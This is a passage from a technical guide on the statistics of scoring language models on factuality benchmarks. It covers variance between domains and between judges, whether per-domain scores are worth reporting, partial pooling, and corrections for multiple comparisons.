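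But in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, cases accounted for no more than about 2% of the variance in scores on a Korean exam. Most of the variance came from items within cases, so adding items to each case would improve the exam more than adding cases. An evaluator should therefore run a pilot with several models and several domains before deciding whether to add domains or items. The pilot needs more than three or four domains, because that few would give a very imprecise estimate of how much scores vary between domains.

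### When the domains are a fixed list

If the library repeated the test, it would use the same four domains with new questions, because it isn't trying to measure knowledge in general. In generalizability theory, such a list of domains is called fixed.

Huebner, Skar and Huang explain in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* that differences between domains no longer count as error in this case, because no other domains could have been drawn. The model × domain component moves from the error to the quantity being measured. If a model is unusually good at law, the library wants the score to reflect that.

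The same 1,000 questions can therefore give very different standard errors for different claims. This table uses the invented components from before and weights all domains equally.

| Claim about a model's error rate | How the four domains were chosen | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Across these four domains | They are the whole list | 1.3 points |
| Across a list of 16 domains | At random from the 16 | 6.9 points |
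| Across all fields of knowledge | At random from a very long list | 7.9 points |

The middle row is smaller than the bottom one because the test has already covered a quarter of the list. Keller and colleagues apply the same idea to questions when they distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. An evaluator can treat the domains as fixed and the questions as a sample, as the library does.

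Treating domains as fixed makes a score look more reliable, so evaluators may be tempted to do this and then describe the score as if it covered other domains too. Huebner, Skar and Huang give an example from writing tests. Second-language teachers might rate grammar in great detail, while teachers of students' first language might hardly rate it at all. Each group could treat its own criteria as fixed, but a claim about writing in general would have to account for the choice of criteria.

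The same applies to AA-Omniscience. Its six domains can serve as a fixed list if the claim is only about them. They are not a random sample of all fields, so the formula for sampled domains would give only a rough idea of how uncertain a broader claim is. The formula can't account for a deliberate choice of domains that favours fields where models do unusually well.

### Errors that more questions can't remove

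If one model judges every answer, some of its biases affect all the tested models equally and cancel out when those models are compared. Others favour particular models, perhaps because the judge is more likely to accept a certain style of answer. The variance from this model × judge component shrinks only when the evaluator adds judges.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect with 350,000 judgments. Up to nine judges scored the same answers from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, the generalizability coefficient approaches

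- **ceiling** = model variance / (model variance + model × judge variance)

With all nine judges, the ceilings for the four sets ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, so a single judge could never reach 0.8. Three of the nine were included to test the method, one of them deliberately weak. With only the six current judges, the ceilings ranged from 0.798 to 0.93, and only the chatbot test MT-Bench fell short of 0.8. It needed five judges to reach 0.8 with 30 questions.

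None of the four sets tests factuality, and the results depended heavily on the grading method. When Anand used MT-Bench's own grading instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to three on matched material. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though an answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same answer shown second. A judge has little discretion when comparing a date with a reference date, though more when grading a long answer, so the ceiling is probably higher for short factual questions than for a general score from 0 to 5.

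As a hypothetical example for the library, suppose that acceptable judges would give the same model error rates that vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points.

| Items | Judges | Standard error from items | Standard error from judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.25 points | 3.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.25 points | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |

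Adding two judges reduces the standard error far more than adding 9,000 questions. An evaluator who ignores the variation between judges would report a standard error of 0.4 points in the middle row, when the true figure is about 3. In simulations, Messing found that confidence intervals that ignore this variation contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three judges and three versions of the grading prompt instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using every combination in the study cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

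Several judges can still share a bias. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated ratings in which three judging models all favoured longer answers. The combined ratings had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and agreed well with human ratings, and the usual checks didn't detect the bias. Kishore found it only by testing whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with answer length.

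People therefore have to check some of the grades. Suppose the judge marks 22% of 1,000 answers as wrong, and people review 200 of them chosen at random. Of those 200, the judge marked 44 as wrong and the reviewers marked 36, which is four percentage points fewer. Subtracting four points from 22% gives a corrected error rate of 18%. If the judge and the reviewers disagreed on 20 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 points from the 200 human grades alone.

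The library can get more from the same number of reviews by checking some domains more heavily than others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata (here, domains) and badly in others, especially if most items are in the strata where it does well. If the judge's ratings rarely differed from human ratings on software but often did on law, the library should spend more of its 200 reviews on law and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

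## When is a separate score for each domain worth reporting?

With 250 questions in each of its four domains, the library could publish a score for each domain beside the overall one. Most benchmarks do something similar. Bean and colleagues counted 363 that report separate scores for some subset of the items, such as the hard ones, and 91 that don't. Readers tend to treat these scores as a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Schools and licensing boards have published such profiles of people for decades, but specialists who checked them found that many domain scores measured a person's ability in the domain less accurately than the total score did.

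### Reliability

A score in law is partly luck, because another set of law questions could have suited the model better or worse. The model's true score is its average over all such sets. Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, uses the standard definition:

- **reliability** = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. It also equals the correlation that one would expect between scores on two parallel versions of the test.

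A score's reliability depends on the models tested as well as on the questions. Suppose error rates in law are around 30%, and the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across a wide range of models but only 2 points among the leading few.

| Models | Law questions | Variance from true differences | Variance from chance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 250 | 64 | 8.4 | 0.88 |
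| Wide range | 14 | 64 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Leading few | 250 | 4 | 8.4 | 0.32 |

The same 250 questions separate good models from bad ones well and separate the leading models badly.

### Haberman's test

A test taker's true score in a domain can be estimated from either the domain score or the total score. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, advises reporting the domain score only if it gives the better estimate.

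To compare the two, Haberman starts from the crudest possible estimate, which gives every test taker the domain average. Each predictor's accuracy is the proportion by which it reduces the mean squared error of that estimate:

- **accuracy of the domain score** = reliability of the domain score
- **accuracy of the total** = (true correlation)² × reliability of the total

The true correlation is the correlation between domain scores and total scores after chance error is removed from both. The total loses accuracy as a measure of any one domain because it includes other domains, which lowers this correlation, and because it contains some chance error.

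Suppose the domain score has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.92.

| True correlation | Accuracy of the domain score | Accuracy of the total | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95² × 0.92 = 0.83 | Total |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80² × 0.92 = 0.59 | Domain score |

The domain score and the total score are equally accurate when the true correlation is 0.87. Brennan expresses this comparison as test length. If the domain has 20 questions, the total score is as accurate as a score from 42 domain questions at a correlation of 0.95, but only as accurate as one from 12 at 0.80.

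*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the test to an American exam for future primary school teachers, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects.

| Subject | Accuracy of the subject score | Accuracy of the total | Accuracy of both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
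| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only mathematics passes. The last column uses a weighted average of the subject score and the total, which is more accurate than either alone in all four subjects. For example, an invented candidate, Mary, got 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 based on the mathematics score alone, 18.3 based on the total, and 14.4 based on the combination.

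A survey of 25 tests found 16 in which no domain score was worth reporting separately. In simulations, a domain usually needed about 20 questions to merit its own score, and its correlation with other domains, corrected for chance errors, had to be below about 0.85. Even a domain with many questions may not qualify. On one school reading test, a 55-question vocabulary score had a reliability of 0.85, but the total score predicted true vocabulary scores slightly better, at 0.87.

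Domain scores from short tests can be misleading. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 373 people did well in science and poorly in mathematics. On each of the other two forms, only about half of them scored higher in science than in mathematics. A college that used the first form to send these people to extra mathematics classes would have based that decision largely on noise.

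Evaluators of language models also have the problem of testing few models. Haberman's test requires estimates of the reliabilities and the correlation, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the method ignores the uncertainty in those estimates. That may matter little with thousands of examinees, but with 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.49 to 0.93, which includes the break-even point of 0.87. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to add a significance test, but with so few models the result will often be inconclusive.

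### Eight domains in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, from which HLE-Diamond derives, has 2,500 expert-level questions under eight subject labels: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computer science and AI, engineering, humanities and social science, and "other". *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether these labels correspond to separate abilities.

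They started with 37 models and the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't need an image. They kept the 29 models that gave usable answers to at least 95% of the questions, then dropped 85 questions that all 29 got wrong. The models' average accuracy on the remaining 428 questions was 17%.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson's main analysis treated each question as a list of 29 results, one for each model. If chemistry is a separate ability, chemistry questions should have similar lists, because the same models will tend to get them right. They used principal component analysis to condense the lists into a few dimensions that capture as much of the variation as possible. They then calculated how much of the variation in the first three dimensions the subject labels explained.

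The labels explained 3.5%. Some of that would occur by chance, so they simulated 29 models with a single general ability answering the same questions. In those simulations, the labels explained 3.1% on average, and more than 4.2% in only one simulation out of 20. The observed 3.5% is well within the range expected from a single ability.

They also made three other checks:

- After they removed the effect of general ability, results on two questions from the same domain were hardly more alike than results on two questions from different domains.
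- In the four domains with at least 50 questions, ability in the domain correlated with overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. That looks a little low for a single ability, but in the simulations the lowest of the four averaged 0.82.
- Rankings of the models were less consistent between domains than a single ability would predict. The median rank correlation between two domains was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the simulations. Only 0.6% of the simulations had a figure as low as 0.43.

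A negative result is weak evidence if the test would have missed a real effect, so Sharma and colleagues also simulated models with two or three separate abilities, each covering a group of domains, and recorded how often each check detected those abilities.

| Correlation between the abilities | Detected by the main analysis | Detected by the ranking check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 13–14% |
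| 0.8 | 79% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80–97% |

The main analysis would almost certainly have detected clearly distinct abilities, but it would usually have missed the difference between abilities that correlate at 0.9, so small differences between domains remain possible.

The ranking check is harder to explain, because a median of 0.43 is typical of simulations in which the abilities correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, and the main analysis should have easily detected separate abilities at that level of correlation. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domains don't behave as separate abilities, although a model's rank shifts somewhat from domain to domain. Their simulations grouped the eight domains into at most three abilities, and they warn that none of the checks would reveal an ability that cuts across the domain labels, such as careful calculation.

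Three of the domains also had fewer than 30 questions each, and the models were not a random sample. The questions measured mid-range models most precisely and the two or three strongest much less precisely. A buyer choosing among the strongest models should therefore be wary of small differences, even in the total score.

### Recall and abstention

This is good evidence against reading the exam's domain scores as a profile of reasoning skills, but it is weaker evidence about factuality, because the exam's writers tried to make its questions impossible to answer by simple retrieval, while factuality questions often require arbitrary facts that a model has to have seen. Two models with the same general ability could have been trained on different amounts of medical text, which would affect their recall of drug names more than their performance on a logic puzzle.

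Multiple choice also changes what the test measures. A model can eliminate bad options without knowing the answer, and abstaining doesn't improve its score. A developer could train a model to be cautious about medicine but not about film, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't show this.

An evaluator could settle this by repeating the analysis on a factuality benchmark, once for accuracy and once for abstention. This requires each model's result on each question, not only the averages. The strong correlations between law, research and medicine in HALLUHARD suggest that recall might have a large general component too. If so, that component may partly reflect model size, as it seems to in the reasoning tasks that Kearns analysed.

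### Ranking models and knowing the error rate

Haberman's test asks whether a domain score helps to tell test takers apart. A hospital choosing a chatbot also needs to know how often it will be wrong about medicine. Suppose three models have these error rates:

| | Medicine | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Model C | 20% | 40% | 30% |

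The average ranks the models in the same order as the medicine score, so the medicine score adds nothing to the ranking. But a hospital that took Model A's average error rate as its error rate in medicine would expect twice as many errors as the model would make. A hospital that could test the model only on history questions would be even further off.

In principle, one can still predict the medicine rate from the average. Haberman's estimate starts from the mean score in the domain and adjusts it according to the test taker's total. In this example, the mean for medicine is 15%, and Model A's average is five points better than the overall mean of 25%, so the estimate is 10%. But the calculation is possible only if someone has already tested models on medicine and published the mean.

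Domain error rates are therefore worth publishing even when they fail Haberman's test, as long as their margins of error are small enough for the decision they inform. The evaluator should avoid presenting them as evidence that one model is especially good at medicine and another at history.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, make a related case for showing how uneven a model's results are. Their measure, Harmony, is high when a model performs about equally well in every part of a benchmark. Harmony varied widely across 19 benchmarks, and where it was low, the overall score was more likely to exaggerate how broadly competent a model was. This is consistent with the results from Humanity's Last Exam, because a field can be hard for every model without changing how the models rank.

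### Partial pooling

Some domains will have too few questions for a usable error rate. An evaluator could report the noisy rate anyway or fall back on the model's overall rate. Partial pooling is a compromise. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, describe how it pulls each estimate towards the overall mean, with the most uncertain estimates moving furthest. In its simplest form,

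- **pooled rate** = *B* × domain's own rate + (1 − *B*) × overall mean
- ***B*** = variance between domains / (variance between domains + sampling variance of the domain's rate)

Suppose a model's average error rate across domains is 25%, and its true rates in different domains have a standard deviation of 8 points. In three domains it gets exactly half the questions wrong.

| Questions in the domain | Observed error rate | Standard error | *B* | Pooled rate | Standard error after pooling |
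|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50% | 13.4 points | 0.26 | 31.6% | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 50% | 5.0 points | 0.72 | 43.0% | 4.2 points |
| 250 | 50% | 3.2 points | 0.86 | 46.6% | 2.9 points |

With 14 questions, seven wrong answers could easily be bad luck, so the estimate moves most of the way to 25%. With 250 questions, it hardly moves.

Partial pooling can greatly narrow the range of estimates. In a study of coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the estimated benefits in eight schools ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. After partial pooling, the estimates ranged from 5 to 11 points.

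In practice, evaluators estimate all the quantities at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) did this in *HiBayES* for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Accuracy was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, and pooling barely changed either figure because the samples were so large. Pooling affected the overall result more. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, but their overall estimate is midway between the two domains' accuracies. This effectively gives the domains equal weight, so the library would still have to apply its own weights to the pooled rates.

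The mixed models that Keller and colleagues recommend in the NIST report use the same idea. In a mixed model, the analyst estimates some quantities separately and pools others by treating them as draws from a shared distribution. Keller and colleagues pooled the question difficulties, and an evaluator could add a pooled effect for each domain if the test covers enough domains. NIST reports that in GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties had little to do with how hard the question writers had said the questions were. A designer who relied on the writers' labels to make two domains equally hard could therefore fail without noticing.

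Brennan objects that pooled estimates are biased for the individual, because they lower high scores and raise low ones. They are more accurate on average, but they make an unusual domain look too typical. If the model in the example truly has a 50% error rate in the 14-question domain, and that domain is drug interactions, a published rate of 31.6% dangerously understates the risk. The evaluator should print the raw rate and the number of questions beside the pooled rate. Domains where errors have serious consequences need more questions, even when scores are pooled.

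### False alarms across many domains

The more domains an evaluator compares, the more differences will appear by chance. If two models are equally good in every domain, a test at the usual 5% level will still find a difference in about one domain out of 20. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^*k* for *k* independent tests:

| Domains compared | Chance of at least one false alarm |
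|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 42 | 88% |

Leaderboards involve many more comparisons than this. Ten models form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in six domains takes 270 tests. If all ten models were equally good, one would expect 13 or 14 of those tests to show a difference by chance.

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 domains, a difference is significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.25%. The ranking result from Humanity's Last Exam remains significant after this correction. Sharma and colleagues made four checks, so the threshold is 1.25%, and the result's *p*-value was 0.6%.

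The correction also hides real differences. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences found, rather than the chance of having any. Gelman and colleagues compare the methods using data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites. The programme's benefit was statistically significant at seven sites with no correction, six with the less strict method and five with Bonferroni.

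They prefer partial pooling to either correction. They would argue that two models are never exactly equally good, so the useful question is whether the evaluator has the direction and size of the difference right. They simulated the eight-school study 1,000 times with small true differences between schools. Without pooling, 7% of the comparisons were significant and 63% of those had the right direction, compared with 0.5% and 89% with partial pooling.

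Pooled models can still need a correction for multiple comparisons, so Luettgau and colleagues' claim that theirs need none is too confident as a general rule. *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (2019) finds that such models are not immune to the problem and proposes an index for checking whether a particular analysis is likely to keep false alarms under control. When pooling is weak, as it is with large samples, the estimates hardly change and the evaluator is making nearly the same comparisons as without pooling.

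### The worst domain

A model's worst domain is useful to know, since the overall score can hide it. But the worst of several scores tends to reflect bad luck as well as real weakness. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 42 topics, with 14 questions per topic. On average, its worst topic will have an observed error rate of about 45%. With four domains of 250 questions each, the worst would average only 22.6%.

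The smallest domains also have the noisiest rates, so they rank first or last more often than they should. In the subset of Humanity's Last Exam, engineering had the lowest average accuracy, 13%, and also the fewest questions, 18. Engineering may really be harder for these models, but a different set of 18 questions could have placed it in the middle of the ranking.

An evaluator who reports the worst domain should include the number of questions and a wider margin of error. For the library's four domains, the Bonferroni correction uses 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the margin for law from 5.7 points to 7.2. A better check is to write new questions for the worst domain and test the model again. If the first result was mostly bad luck, the second will be closer to the average.

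The same caution applies to ranking models by their worst domain. A developer could improve its model's rank by running the test several times and publishing the best run, and chance would affect the rank more in a benchmark with many small domains. The library's separate test on emergencies doesn't have this selection problem, because the staff chose emergencies for the harm an error could do, before seeing any results.
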